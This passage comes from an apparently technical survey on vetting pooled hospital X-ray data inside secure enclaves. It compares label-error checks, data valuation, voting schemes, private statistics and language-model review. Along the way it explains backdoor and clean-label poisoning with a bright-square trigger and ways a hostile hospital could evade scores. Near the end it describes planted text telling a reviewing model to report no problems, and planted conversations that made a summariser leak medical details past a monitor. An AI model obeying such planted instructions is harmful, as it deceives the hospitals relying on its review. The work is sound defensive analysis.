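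An attacker that supplies most of the data for a class, or for a recognisable kind of patient, can make the check remove honest hospitals' correct labels. Suppose the pool has 500 scans of fungal pneumonia, and a hostile hospital supplies 400 of them with the label "healthy". The model will mostly call such scans healthy, so the false labels stay. If the hospital adds enough invented patients of the same kind, the probability of "healthy" could pass its threshold for the other 100 scans too. The check would then remove the only correct labels. It also misses clean-label poison, because those labels are correct.

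It might be better to split the data by hospital and predict each hospital's labels with a model trained on the other four. That model would have had no training scans with the square, so it would probably call most of the 400 scans pneumonia. The program could also count each hospital's flags in each direction. Random slips should go both ways, while 1,000 flags from "healthy" to "pneumonia" and almost none in reverse would suggest a different labeling convention or an attack. The experiments above don't test this split, and it would make honest differences between hospitals look even more like errors. Haghifam and colleagues studied a private test for conflicts between two datasets, which might also detect such a difference but can't determine which hospital is right.

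### What the code can do with a flag

Dropping the flagged records is the option with the most evidence. Li and colleagues removed the flagged images in 22 tests and retrained, which raised accuracy by 11.6 percentage points on average. The largest gains, up to 47 points, came when 60 per cent of the labels were wrong. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points. When all the labels were correct, the method removed at most 1.2 per cent of the images, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.13 points.

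Removing flagged records can improve accuracy even when most of the flags are wrong. In one of Northcutt and colleagues' experiments on a million Amazon reviews, confident learning removed 246,000 reviews, although the researchers estimated that less than 4 per cent of the whole collection was mislabelled. Accuracy rose from 84 to 90 per cent, measured against uncorrected labels.

The code could keep a flagged record but give it less weight in training, which would preserve some of the information in a rare case. The evidence for this is weaker. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 20 per cent wrong labels, an older method that adjusts the weight of doubtful labels during training reached 78 to 81 per cent accuracy, about the same as doing nothing. That method identifies doubtful labels differently from confident learning, so the result doesn't directly compare dropping records with down-weighting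 the same ones.

Flagged labels can be corrected automatically. If there are only two possible labels, this means switching to the other one, as *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* did with the cases that Cleanlab flagged in medical data. If 51 per cent of 1,000 flags are right, switching corrects 510 labels and spoils 490. If only 40 per cent are right, it adds 200 wrong labels to the pool overall. Dropping the flagged records instead would not create new errors.

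Correction can work well with a more accurate detector. In one example from Chaudhry and colleagues, further training on automatically corrected labels reduced a model's errors by 33.8 per cent. With more than two labels, the code also has to choose the right replacement. In the document collection, when a flagged page was mislabelled and the reviewers could name the correct category, the model had suggested that category 67 to 89 per cent of the time. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) have a language model predict a text's label again and use its answer when it differs from the original. They developed this for subjective labels such as emotions, which may have no single correct answer.

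The enclave could send each hospital the identifiers of its own flagged scans, and a radiologist there could look at them. This restores human review without showing anyone another hospital's records. At a minute per scan, 600 flags would take ten hours. Human correction can be worth the effort. When Larson and Leach trained models on labels their reviewers had corrected, average accuracy per category on documents from other sources rose by 1.6 to 9.6 points. But their reviewers checked every page, and checking only the flagged pages would have missed most of the errors.

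The list of flags also reveals much more than a single verdict would. It amounts to 40,000 yes-or-no answers from a model trained on all five hospitals' data, and it would show the hostile hospital which of its false labels the check had caught. The hospital with the different convention would review its 1,000 flagged scans and confirm every label, so the hospitals would still have to agree on what counts as pneumonia.

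A hospital could instead run the check at its own site. With two labels, under Li and colleagues' method it would send an auditor only eight numbers per scan, plus a few totals. When they tried to reconstruct images from such numbers, they picked the right one out of 1,000 candidates 0.67 per cent of the time. But the hospital would need a copy of the trained model, which can reveal other hospitals' data. A hostile hospital could also send false numbers unless an enclave at its site computed them.

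## Experiments that score hidden contributions on held-out data

Data valuation measures whether a hospital's records make the model better. The enclave trains one model with the hospital's records and another without them, tests both on a held-out set, and reports the difference in accuracy as the hospital's score. A check for wrong labels can't show this difference because it only compares the hospital's records with the rest of the pool. Data valuation doesn't require a definition of good data, and the enclave releases only one number per hospital.

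### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest score, leave-one-out, is the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data minus the accuracy of one trained without one contributor's data. Suppose there are three hospitals, A, B and C, and an untrained model is right half the time.

| Training data from | Accuracy on the held-out set |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 |
| A | 0.80 |
| B | 0.78 |
| C | 0.50 |
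| A and B | 0.86 |
| A and C | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.78 |
| A, B and C | 0.86 |

A's leave-one-out score is 0.86 − 0.78, or 0.08. B's is 0.06 and C's is 0. These scores add up to 0.14, although the combined data raised accuracy by 0.36. A and B have similar records, so when one leaves, the other makes up most of the loss. If B's records were exact copies of A's, both would score 0, and a consortium that dropped everyone with a score of 0 would lose both parties' data.

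The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this overlap by averaging a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa (2023), in *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, write it as

value of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S and i) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i, |S| is the size of the group, n is the number of contributors and v is the accuracy that a group's data achieve. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

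Three hospitals can join in six orders. A adds 0.30 in the three orders where it joins before B and 0.08 in the three where it joins after, so its value is the average, 0.19. B adds 0.28 when it joins before A and 0.06 when it joins after, so its value is 0.17. C never adds anything, so its value is 0. The values now add up to 0.36.

The Shapley value requires a lot of training, because the number of groups doubles with each new contributor. If training on all five hospitals' data takes 20 hours and training time is proportional to dataset size, leave-one-out takes 100 hours, including the full model, and the Shapley value takes 320. With ten hospitals and the same 20 hours for the full pool, the Shapley value would take more than 10,000 hours.

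### Why a backdoor still earns a positive score

Suppose hospital B hides the bright-square backdoor in its data. The adaptive backdoors that Qi and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about half a percentage point. If B's backdoor lowers the accuracy of every model trained on its data by the same amount, B's leave-one-out score falls from 0.06 to 0.055 and its Shapley value from 0.17 to 0.165. B still looks like a valuable contributor, because its thousands of good records more than make up for 400 bad ones. Nobody would notice the drop, because nobody knows what B would have scored without the poison.

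The held-out set could reveal the backdoor only if it contained correctly labeled pneumonia scans with the square. The hospitals would have to know the trigger to include such scans.

Scoring each record separately might catch some of the poison. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets*, use a version of the Shapley value that replaces the trained model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a scan by looking at the K most similar training records. The values then follow from sorting the N training records by their distance from a held-out scan, with no training. The farthest record gets 1/N if its label matches the held-out scan's and 0 if it doesn't. Moving inwards, record number i gets

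value of record i + 1, plus (matchᵢ − matchᵢ₊₁) × min(K, i) / (K × i),

where match is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. Take K = 1 and three records, of which only the middle one has the wrong label. The farthest gets 1/3, the middle one −1/6 and the nearest 5/6.

A pneumonia scan with a small square in the corner still resembles other pneumonia scans. If B labels it "healthy", it should often be the misleading neighbour and get a negative value. Clean-label poison should mostly score well because its labels are right. These are predictions rather than results, since Peng and colleagues designed the method to divide revenue among data sellers, not to find poison.

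### Scoring data under encryption

Many private valuation systems are meant for data markets, where a buyer wants to know what a dataset is worth before paying, but the seller won't reveal it before the sale. The systems described here compute on encrypted or secret-shared data instead of using enclaves. This is slow, so most of the design work goes into reducing the amount of computation on protected data.

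Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical, Private Assurance of the Value of Collaboration via Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, hide only the labels. In their example, the buyer is an antivirus company with a model and a held-out set, and the seller is another company offering labelled malware. Both can see the programs themselves, so the buyer can do most of the training unencrypted. It uses the seller's labels only in encrypted form, and the seller adds noise before decrypting the result. On a set of 16,680 Android apps, accuracy was 85.7 per cent with the buyer's own data, 91.7 per cent with the protocol at one noise setting, and 94.7 per cent with ordinary training on the combined data. The noise makes the trained model somewhat worse, so the buyer can see an improvement but still has a reason to pay for the full improvement.

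In Zheng and colleagues' system, each hospital trains its own model, and the system averages the models of a group's members instead of training a new one on their data. Encryption protects the models, and two servers each hold a random-looking share of the held-out records. If two models both classify a held-out record correctly, the system skips that record when testing their average. Zheng and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, the averaged model must also classify such a record correctly. For a small image network it usually does, and skipping these records cut the time from about 11 hours to 3.

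Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, replace training with a formula. They treat the model's output as a linear function of small changes to its weights, and calculate two changes: the one that the seller's data would cause and the one that would best fit the buyer's held-out data. The score depends on how far the first change goes in the direction of the second. For a model with only two weights, suppose the buyer's data call for a change of (3, 4) and the seller's data would cause (6, 0). The seller then supplies

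(6 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = 18/25,

or 72 per cent of the change the buyer wants.

This also shows how the score could miss a backdoor. If poison added a further change of (−4, 3), the seller's total would be (2, 3), but the score would still be 18/25, because a change at right angles to the one the buyer wants doesn't affect it. A real backdoor wouldn't be exactly at right angles, but an attacker who knew the buyer's direction could aim for that.

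In 18 tests on unencrypted images, Wang and colleagues' scores correlated with the reference values at 0.83 to 0.97, while the correlations for five other methods ranged from −0.92 to 0.99. The reference values measured distance between tasks, not the accuracy gained by training on the data, so the tests don't directly show that the scores predict how much accuracy a buyer would gain.

*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) scores a seller's data without simulating training. The seller picks a small representative subset of its records. The buyer names records at random, and the seller proves for each, without revealing it, that the subset contains a similar record. The buyer's model then makes predictions for the subset, and the score combines three averages: how wrong the model is, how unsure it is, and how much the records differ from one another.

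Treating a model's mistakes on data as a sign of the data's value makes sense only if the labels are right. Suppose the model gives a scan a 95 per cent probability of pneumonia. With the standard loss, that scan adds 0.05 to the hospital's score if its label is "pneumonia" and 3.0 if its label is "healthy", so a hostile hospital could raise its score by mislabelling scans. Wong and colleagues assume that the data are authentic, for instance because the original source signed them, but the five hospitals can't assume this about one another's data.

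The systems also differ in whom they require each party to trust.

| System | Security assumptions | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Asghar and colleagues | Both parties follow the protocol | For 16,680 apps, 23 hours in the results table but at most about 3 in the text, not counting noise prepared in advance |
| Zheng and colleagues | Everyone follows the protocol, and nobody colludes | 2 minutes to 21 hours for five contributors, without skipping |
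| Peng and colleagues | Parties may cheat, but the others will detect it | 119 seconds to check 32 megabytes against a published hash, according to Wang and colleagues |
| Wong and colleagues | Either party may cheat, but set-up needs a trusted party | 45 seconds for a small digit classifier, and under 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters, after preparation |
| Wang and colleagues | Buyer and seller may cheat, but the trading platform follows the protocol and colludes with neither | 2 hours 23 minutes for one batch of data |

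"Cheating" here means departing from the protocol or swapping the dataset. Peng and colleagues have the seller publish a hash of its data beforehand, so that the buyer can check a random sample of blocks. If the seller changed 1 per cent of the blocks, the buyer has a 95 per cent chance of detecting this by checking 299 of them, however large the dataset is. Like any such commitment, the hash doesn't help detect poison that was in the data before the seller published it.

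### The argument against enclaves

Wang and colleagues give three reasons for not using an enclave: it needs expensive dedicated hardware, it requires trust in the manufacturer, and researchers keep finding side-channel and physical attacks. Peng and colleagues also object to the extra trust and the side channels. *TEE.fail* and *DDRop* show that the attacks are a serious concern. But SecDVA also requires trust, because its privacy guarantee fails if the trading platform, which prepares the random numbers for the computation, colludes with the buyer or the seller. A hospital choosing between the two approaches would have to decide whether it trusts a chip manufacturer more than a trading platform.

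The enclave is much faster. Wang and colleagues say SecDVA takes about two hours per batch on a large transformer, the type of network behind most language models. However, they measured this on ViT-Tiny, the smallest of the four image transformers they tested, and ran the valuation only on its last attention layer. In unencrypted tests, the largest of the four took 33 times as long as ViT-Tiny. If the two-hour figure is for their standard batch of 32 images, a hospital's 40,000 scans would take about four months on one processor thread, though running batches in parallel would shorten this. The computation also exchanged 6,674 gigabytes of messages over a simulated 10-gigabit local network. Sending them over a 1-gigabit link would take about 15 hours.

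The same valuation took about three and a half minutes on unencrypted datasets of 10,000 images. An enclave should take about as long, because it works on unencrypted records and slows most computation only slightly. It could also train the models instead of using the approximation, which is hardly possible under MPC. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a four-layer network under MPC took more than three and a half hours, even with weaker security than theirs.

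Encryption may still be the better choice for a buyer and a seller who will never share hardware, especially if the model is small. The five hospitals have already agreed to train in an enclave, so they can run the valuation there too without having to trust anything new.

### Letting the other hospitals judge

Nobody needs to assemble a shared held-out set if each hospital tests the others' data on its own records. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, developed such a system for training in which the data stay at each site:

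1. Each hospital trains the current shared model further on its own records and sends the result to an enclave on the server. The server passes all the models on to an enclave at each hospital.
2. That enclave runs every model on the local hospital's records, stores the output of every layer, and measures how far it has moved from the shared model's output.
3. It compares these movements with those of the hospital's own model, separately for each label, and condenses them into one number per model.
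4. If statistical tests show that some models stand apart, it splits the models into two groups, marks the smaller group as poisoned, and repeats the tests on the rest.
5. The hospitals vote. The server groups similar voting patterns, discards the smaller group of voters, and takes the majority of the others.

The system examines the layers because accuracy alone wouldn't reveal a backdoor. In a wide range of tests, including ones where the sites had very different data, it removed every poisoned model and kept every clean one. An enclave took 29.5 seconds on average to test 20 models. These results come from the system's designers, who also report that it withstood attackers who knew how it worked.

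The enclaves keep the models secret, but a hostile hospital can still load false records into its own enclave, and the attested code will then produce a false vote. Rieger and colleagues therefore assume that fewer than half of the participants are hostile. Even then, a simple majority vote could fail. With two hostile hospitals out of five, a single mistake by an honest one would let a poisoned model through, so the server compares whole voting patterns first.

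The five hospitals could adapt CrowdGuard to their pool by training one model on each contribution inside the enclave. Training five models on 40,000 records each takes about as much computation as training one on 200,000. The enclave would draw the validation records from the sealed contributions, so no hospital could prepare a separate set just for voting. But CrowdGuard checks for changes relative to a shared model over repeated rounds, and its results might not hold for five models trained separately.

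SafeNet, which Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea proposed in 2022, also trains one model per owner. It tests each model on validation data and drops those that do badly. The remaining models vote on each new case and are never merged. A backdoored model can pass the test because it does well on ordinary data. SafeNet doesn't try to detect what a contributor did, but limits their influence by giving each model only one vote.

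Suppose four honest hospitals' models each correctly recognise 90 per cent of pneumonia scans and make their mistakes independently, while a fifth, hostile hospital's model calls every scan with the bright square healthy. The majority vote then misses a pneumonia scan with the square only if at least two honest models also miss it, which happens for 5.2 per cent of such scans. The error rate would be 0.9 per cent if all five models were honest, and nearly 100 per cent if a single backdoored model were used instead of a vote. SafeNet's error rate would probably be above 5.2 per cent, because honest models tend to fail on the same difficult scans.

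The result of this calculation is the same whether the hostile hospital planted 400 poisoned scans or 40,000, which is an advantage over every filter that depends on the share of poisoned data. But the result depends heavily on the number of owners, and a hospital group that joined as three separate members would control the vote.

Voting also loses much of the benefit of pooling, because each hospital's model learns from 40,000 records instead of 200,000. If one hospital has nearly all the cases of fungal pneumonia, its model may be the only one that recognises them, and the other four will outvote it.

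### Who supplies the held-out set

In a data market, the buyer supplies the held-out set, which is reasonable because the buyer knows what it needs and pays for the result. A consortium has no obvious party to supply the set, and whoever chooses it largely decides what counts as good data.

If hospital A supplies the held-out set, records that resemble A's will score well, and A's own will probably score best. If A's portable X-ray machine leaves a mark mostly on pneumonia scans, in both the training and held-out sets, A's data will even score higher for training the model to rely on that mark. A could also put altered copies of its training scans in the held-out set, so that a model trained on A's data is tested on versions of the same scans.

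Zheng and colleagues have every participant supply part of the held-out set and assume everyone does so honestly. A hostile hospital could use its part to raise the score of its own poisoned data. Suppose each of the five hospitals supplies 2,000 held-out scans, and the hostile one includes 200 pneumonia scans with the bright square and the label "healthy". A clean model should classify nearly all of these as pneumonia and be marked wrong, while the backdoored model classifies them as healthy and is marked right. That raises the backdoored model's measured accuracy by about two percentage points, far more than the half-point it loses elsewhere because of the backdoor, so the poison improves the hospital's score.

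The enclave could instead draw each hospital's 2,000 scans at random from its sealed contribution and remove them from training. With 400 poisoned scans among 40,000, about 20 would end up in the held-out set, which would add only 0.2 points. The hospitals could also agree to score each contribution only on the other four hospitals' scans, which removes the advantage completely. But then a hospital gets no credit for improving the model on its own patients, even if the model performs worst on them.

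Small sites have this problem under most arrangements. Suppose a rural clinic supplies 2 per cent of the held-out scans, and its data raise accuracy on its own patients from 60 to 80 per cent. Overall accuracy rises by only 0.4 points. If the score gives five sites equal weight, it rises by 4 points, but a fifth of the score then depends on the clinic's 200 scans out of 10,000. Those 200 scans measure the clinic's accuracy only to within several points, and anyone who corrupted them would control that fifth of the score.

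With an outside collection, such as a public set of X-rays, none of the five hospitals would choose the test data. But the collection would favour hospitals whose patients and machines resemble those in it. If the collection is public, a hostile hospital can also download it and train on it before sealing its data.

The mix of labels in the held-out set also matters. About 10 per cent of patients in the hospitals' pool have pneumonia. If the held-out set has the same mix, a hospital that labels every scan "healthy" without looking can produce a model that is about 90 per cent accurate. Asghar and colleagues prove that if the held-out set has equal numbers of both classes, a model trained only on labels like these, assigned without knowledge of the true answer, is right half the time on average.

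When the labels join an existing dataset and uninformed labels don't help on average, the chance that uninformed labels appear to raise accuracy by δ or more is at most e^(−2mδ²), where m is the number of held-out records. The hospitals would need about 3,750 records to keep the chance of an apparent two-point gain below 5 per cent, and about 60,000 for a half-point gain. Asghar and colleagues also give some experimental evidence that uninformed labels do help on average when the existing dataset has too few examples of one class. Even arbitrary labels can then help by making the model less inclined to predict the common class.

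### Noise and strategic contributors

A small, honest contribution may improve accuracy by less than the measurement error. Suppose the hospitals use 4,000 held-out scans, and the models trained with and without a clinic's data disagree on 4 per cent of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 0.3 points, so the hospitals couldn't tell a real gain of 0.2 points from chance. Training the same model twice from different random starting weights can also change its accuracy by a few tenths of a point. The hospitals could average several runs, but each one adds computing time. They also can't keep testing on the same scans after every correction, because the scores become less reliable as contributors adjust their data to improve them.

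Contributors can also manipulate the Shapley value without changing their records. Suppose hospital B from the first example submits the same data under two names, while C stays out. Each of B's identities gets 0.103, so B's total rises from 0.17 to 0.207. A's value falls from 0.19 to 0.153, although neither hospital's data changed.

In *FedMark-FM*, Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen (2026) try to correct for this behaviour in a market for material that improves language models, such as document collections and small add-on models. They group similar contributions and pay less for duplicates. They also base payment on the low end of the estimated range for each contribution's value, and deduct for signs of splitting, poisoning or inflated costs. In a test with poison that planted instructions for the language model, their method selected none of the dishonest contributors. The resulting system was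 7.5 to 8.1 percentage points more accurate than when they selected contributors by volume of data, leave-one-out or a standard Shapley method. They haven't tested it on clinical data.

In their example, simple scoring underpays a hospital with a small, unique collection of medical texts. If few of the test questions are medical, the collection barely changes the average score. Paying by the low end of the range could underpay the rural clinic even more. If its measured gain is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.3, the low end is below zero, and the clinic would get nothing for records that may be unlike any others in the pool.

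## Studies of limited human review through samples, summaries and synthetic previews

Every check described so far is code written before the data arrived, so it catches only the kinds of fault its author thought of. A person who looks at the records can notice others. Larson and Leach's reviewers found many wrong labels that confident learning had missed. *Data Quality Assessments* (2026), an overview of methods, makes a similar point about interviews: people who work with the data every day can judge suspicious cases and trace the cause of a problem, which fixed rules can't do.

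A person can easily see some faults that a schema check would miss. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) mentions two public collections of handwriting that store brightness in opposite directions, so that black in one is white in the other. If one of the five hospitals exported its X-rays with the brightness inverted, every pixel would still be within the permitted range, but a radiologist would see the problem in the first scan.

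The hospitals could regain some ability to inspect the data by disclosing a few real records, publishing noisy statistics, generating artificial records that resemble the real ones, or having a language model read the data inside the enclave.

### Disclosing a sample

Suppose the enclave shows a reviewer n records drawn at random from one hospital's contribution. If a share p of the hospital's records is bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance, n must be about 3/p.

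| Bad records among 40,000 | Chance that 100 records include one | Records needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 400 | 63% | About 300 |
| 200 | 39% | About 600 |
| 100 | 22% | About 1,200 |

So a small sample is likely to catch careless labelling but likely to miss a backdoor. The hospitals should also sample each contribution separately, because it would take about 3,000 draws from the whole pool of 200,000 to find any of the same 200 bad records.

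The reviewer also has to recognise poisoned records in the sample. A single pneumonia scan labelled "healthy" looks like a clerical error, even with a bright square in the corner, and a reviewer would probably have to see two before suspecting the square. If the contribution contains 400 such scans, a random sample of 100 records has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least two, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 470 records. Clean-label poison is much harder to recognise. At the miss rate of Zeng and colleagues' experts, a reviewer who saw three clean-label poisoned scans would miss them all about two-thirds of the time.

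The enclave has to draw the sample itself, after the hospital has sealed its data, because a hospital that picked its own 600 records would leave out the bad ones. A host working with the hostile hospital might also restart the enclave until it drew a favorable sample. To prevent this, each hospital can commit to a secret random number beforehand, and the enclave can combine all five numbers to choose the records.

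A filter can make sampling far more efficient. In the X-ray run where only 31 per cent of Tamang's top-ranked images were poisoned, ten images drawn from that group would include at least one poisoned image 98 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for ten drawn from the whole dataset. A filter too inaccurate to delete records automatically can therefore still help choose which records a person reviews. The drawback is that the unusual records a filter selects often belong to unusual patients, who are the easiest to identify.

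Redaction reduces the harm to patients but can remove the evidence. Software that blacks out names printed in the corner of a scan might also black out the bright square. Redaction also misses some identifying details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had four language models summarise 100 invented medical chats and instructed them to leave out identifying details. The patient's gender remained in 53 to 63 per cent of the summaries, and the age in 2 to 44 per cent, depending on the model.

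The hospitals could instead hire an outside radiologist, bound by contract, who views the scans on a locked-down machine and reports only one of a few agreed findings. Each hospital would then show 600 patients' scans to one person instead of four rival hospitals, and the reviewer could see them unredacted. At a minute per scan, reviewing all the hospitals' scans would take 50 hours. The hospitals would have to trust the reviewer, who could be careless or bribed, and privacy law may still count the review as disclosure.

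### Noisy counts

*APEx* (Ge, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for exploring hidden data with differential privacy. The analyst sets an acceptable error, and the system finds the smallest epsilon that meets it. The data's owner sets a total privacy budget, and the system rejects any query that could exceed it. Analysts can request the number of records in each of several groups, the groups above a certain size, or the few largest groups.

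For L groups that don't overlap, the privacy cost of keeping every count within α of the truth, except with probability β, is about

ε = ln(L/β) / α.

Suppose the reviewer wants the number of patients under each of 100 diagnosis codes at one hospital, with β = 0.0005 as in Ge and colleagues' experiments, and has a total privacy budget of 1. Allowing an error of up to 800 patients, or 2 per cent of the contribution, uses 0.015 of the budget, but an error that large can hide 50 patients with a rare disease or 400 poisoned records filed under a rare code. Cutting the error to 20 patients uses 0.61, which leaves too little for a second such question. If each patient appears in only one of the five contributions, the hospitals can ask the question of all five and use no more of the budget than for one.

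No differential privacy setting can reveal the poisoned records while hiding the patients' records, because the noise depends only on how much one record can change a count. A query can still count a group of 400 accurately, and differential privacy doesn't forbid revealing a group that size. But the reviewer has to know which group to ask about, and the table has no column for the bright square.

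Ge and colleagues tested their system on a real cleaning task, learning rules that recognise when two citations refer to the same publication, which is similar to finding a patient who appears at two hospitals. With 4,000 pairs of citations as training data, the rules performed close to random guessing when the budget was below 0.2 and performed well at about 1. With only 1,000 pairs, the first stage, which narrows down the candidate pairs, needed a budget of at least 1.5. Very strict accuracy requirements used up the budget after a few questions, while very loose ones produced misleading answers. At a budget of 0.5, asking which groups were large enough, instead of how large each one was, left room for more questions and improved the share of true matches found in the first stage by 25 per cent.

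A reviewer can also ask for a single quality score. *Computing Inconsistency Measures Under Differential Privacy* (Mohapatra, He and Gilad, 2025) studies scores for how badly a table breaks rules such as "two records with the same capital must have the same country". The paper shows that the most natural score, whether any rule is broken at all, is unworkable under differential privacy, because one record can change the answer from no to yes and the noise has to hide that change. With ε = 1, if two datasets differ by one record and have different answers, no method can be right on both more than e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent, of the time.

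Counting the violations is also hard, because a single record with a misspelt country can conflict with thousands of others, and hiding that record's effect takes a lot of noise. Mohapatra and colleagues limit how many conflicts the count includes for each record. They also estimate the fewest records that must be deleted to remove all the conflicts, a number that one record can change by at most 1. Their average errors ranged from 1.3 to 67.9 per cent on five real datasets. On stock-market data with very few violations, their error was 7 per cent, compared with more than 120 per cent for an earlier general-purpose method. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes similar scores for how far private data depart from chosen fairness criteria.

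### Artificial records that show real faults

Augenstein and colleagues wanted to help engineers find faults in data on people's phones, which the engineers may not inspect. Engineers normally look at random examples, examples a model gets wrong, or examples from a group for which it does badly. The researchers instead train a generative model on such examples, with differential privacy, and let the engineer look at its output.

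In their first experiment, the data were posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They introduced a bug that joined the first two words of 10 per cent of the sentences, so that "i have" became a single unknown word. An engineer would see that the share of unknown words had risen from 6.5 to 7.6 per cent, but would not know why. They trained one model to write sentences and another to write the unknown words. The first model's sentences began with an unknown word too often, and seven of the second model's ten most likely words were pairs such as "i have" and "you can", so anyone who saw that list would guess that a bug was joining words.

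The second experiment used handwritten characters from 3,400 people. The bug swapped black and white on half of the phones. Augenstein and colleagues split the users by how accurately an existing model classified their handwriting, then trained an image generator on each group. The generator for the low-accuracy group produced characters with inverted colors. They were poorly drawn but good enough to reveal this bug. Judging whether a diagnosis is right would take much better images.

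Both bugs were common, but the bright square is in only 1 per cent of the hostile hospital's scans. When the first bug affected only 1 per cent of sentences, none of the 20 most likely unknown words was two words joined together, and the share of unknown words rose only from 6.52 to 6.63 per cent. Augenstein and colleagues list faults in a small share of the data as an open problem, especially for image generators, which tend to leave out whole kinds of image.

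The privacy guarantees were also weak. The text models had an epsilon of 9.22, which lets one user's data change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 10,000, although such bounds are often loose. The image generators had an epsilon of about ten million, which provides no meaningful guarantee. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that it would fall to between 1.5 and 2.4 in an app with two million users, but five hospitals with 200,000 patients have far fewer people.

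Generators have improved since 2019, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) is a practical guide to making synthetic data with differential privacy. It recommends releasing only the synthetic records and deleting or restricting access to the model that produced them, because an attacker can do less with the records than with the model. It also says that the approach is not yet widely used and that experts still disagree about it. Rare cases remain a problem, and *Position* (2026) quotes one vendor's warning that turning on differential privacy "may remove rare categories".

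Without differential privacy, a synthetic preview would keep more of the rare cases, but its records can then reveal real ones. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026), which develops an audit for synthetic text, describes earlier work in which simple word-sequence models identified planted test records from the synthetic text alone. A preview that clearly showed the hostile hospital's poisoned records might also reveal another hospital's patient with fungal pneumonia.

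### A language model that reads the records

A language model can read every record inside the enclave and answer questions in ordinary words, such as "does this referral letter contradict the diagnosis?" Google already runs a system of this kind for its Recorder app, which transcribes speech. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how it works:

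1. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it, the privacy parameters and how often they may use it.
2. A key service, itself in an enclave, gives the decryption key only to programs that match the policy.
3. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, reads the transcript and assigns it a topic. The program resets the model after each upload, so nothing carries over to the next.
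4. Another program counts the topics, adds noise and releases the totals.

The key service stores the record of spent privacy budget with the keys, so an operator who wipes the record to get more answers also destroys the keys to the data. The hospitals could use the same design to limit the number of verdicts.

The policy doesn't fix what the analyst asks the model. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains that the privacy guarantee holds whatever query an analyst runs, so the analyst can follow up on a surprising answer, which a reviewer who can't see the data otherwise couldn't do. But if the answers decide whether a contribution passes, the hospitals should fix the question and the model too, or the operator could choose a question that every dataset passes.

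The noise would also have to protect a different unit of data. Google's system adds noise to hide any single upload. If a hospital sent its 40,000 records as one upload, the noise would have to hide the whole hospital's data, and the totals would show almost nothing about it.

Noise still removes rare topics when the analyst doesn't name them in advance. Slides on the system, published by the computing association USENIX, give "alien encounter" as an example of a rare topic. Whether the analyst sees it depends on its noisy count. If the hospitals name the categories beforehand, the noise matters much less. At ε = 1, a single noisy count is within 3 of the true count 95 per cent of the time.

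The model's mistakes then matter more than the noise. Suppose each hospital has 40,000 records, and the hostile one has mislabelled 400 of them. If the model detects 90 per cent of the mislabelled records and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the good ones, it reports 1,152 for the hostile hospital (360 mislabelled and 792 good) and 800 for an honest hospital with no mislabelled records. But if an honest hospital's doctors write in an unusual style, the model might wrongly flag 3 per cent of their records and report 1,200. The guarantees that Cheu and colleagues describe concern privacy, not whether the labels are right, so the hospitals would have to measure the model's error rate on each hospital's kind of text before relying on the count. They would also need a model that can read scans. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a design for running generative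 models in enclaves on behalf of several parties, with both text and images.

**Open-ended summaries.** A reviewer may not know which categories to name. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to summarise a large collection of chatbot conversations with differential privacy. The program groups similar conversations, skips groups whose noisy size is too small, and has a language model choose up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. It then counts the keywords, adding noise, and a model writes the summary from the most frequent ones without seeing any conversation. Google has since used the approach to study what people ask its image generators for, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026).

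Liu and colleagues compared the result with summaries made without privacy. At a total epsilon of about 17, the private summaries covered 72 per cent of the topics. At about 5, which is still a loose privacy guarantee, they covered 8 per cent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even a small early step towards more privacy removed 11 per cent of the summaries but 36 per cent of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect the method systematically drops some kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. A language model that judged the summaries gave both kinds less than 1.4 out of 5 on average but preferred the private ones 62 to 70 per cent of the time, so a fluent summary is poor evidence that nothing is missing.

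Summaries can also miss combinations of attributes. *SHIP* (2026) notes that existing methods for discovering categories privately mostly treat each attribute separately. Separate counts of scans with a mark in the corner and scans labelled "healthy" wouldn't reveal that the mark and the label occur together, which is the pairing the backdoor relies on.

A record can contain text addressed to the model, such as an instruction to report no problems. Because Google's system resets the model after each upload, this text can affect only the record's own label. That protects the other records, but the hostile hospital can still put the same text in all 400 of its poisoned records. Cheu and colleagues also don't prevent anyone from submitting invented data.

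Without a formal privacy guarantee, planted records can do more harm. Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, a system that Anthropic uses to study how people use its chatbot. They showed that planted conversations could make a model reveal someone else's medical history in its summaries, and that a second model assigned to catch such leaks missed serious ones. Anthropic has reported that outside testers could not identify any users, but the researchers argue that those tests didn't cover an attacker who plants conversations. The five hospitals can't rule out such an attacker, since one of them may be hostile.

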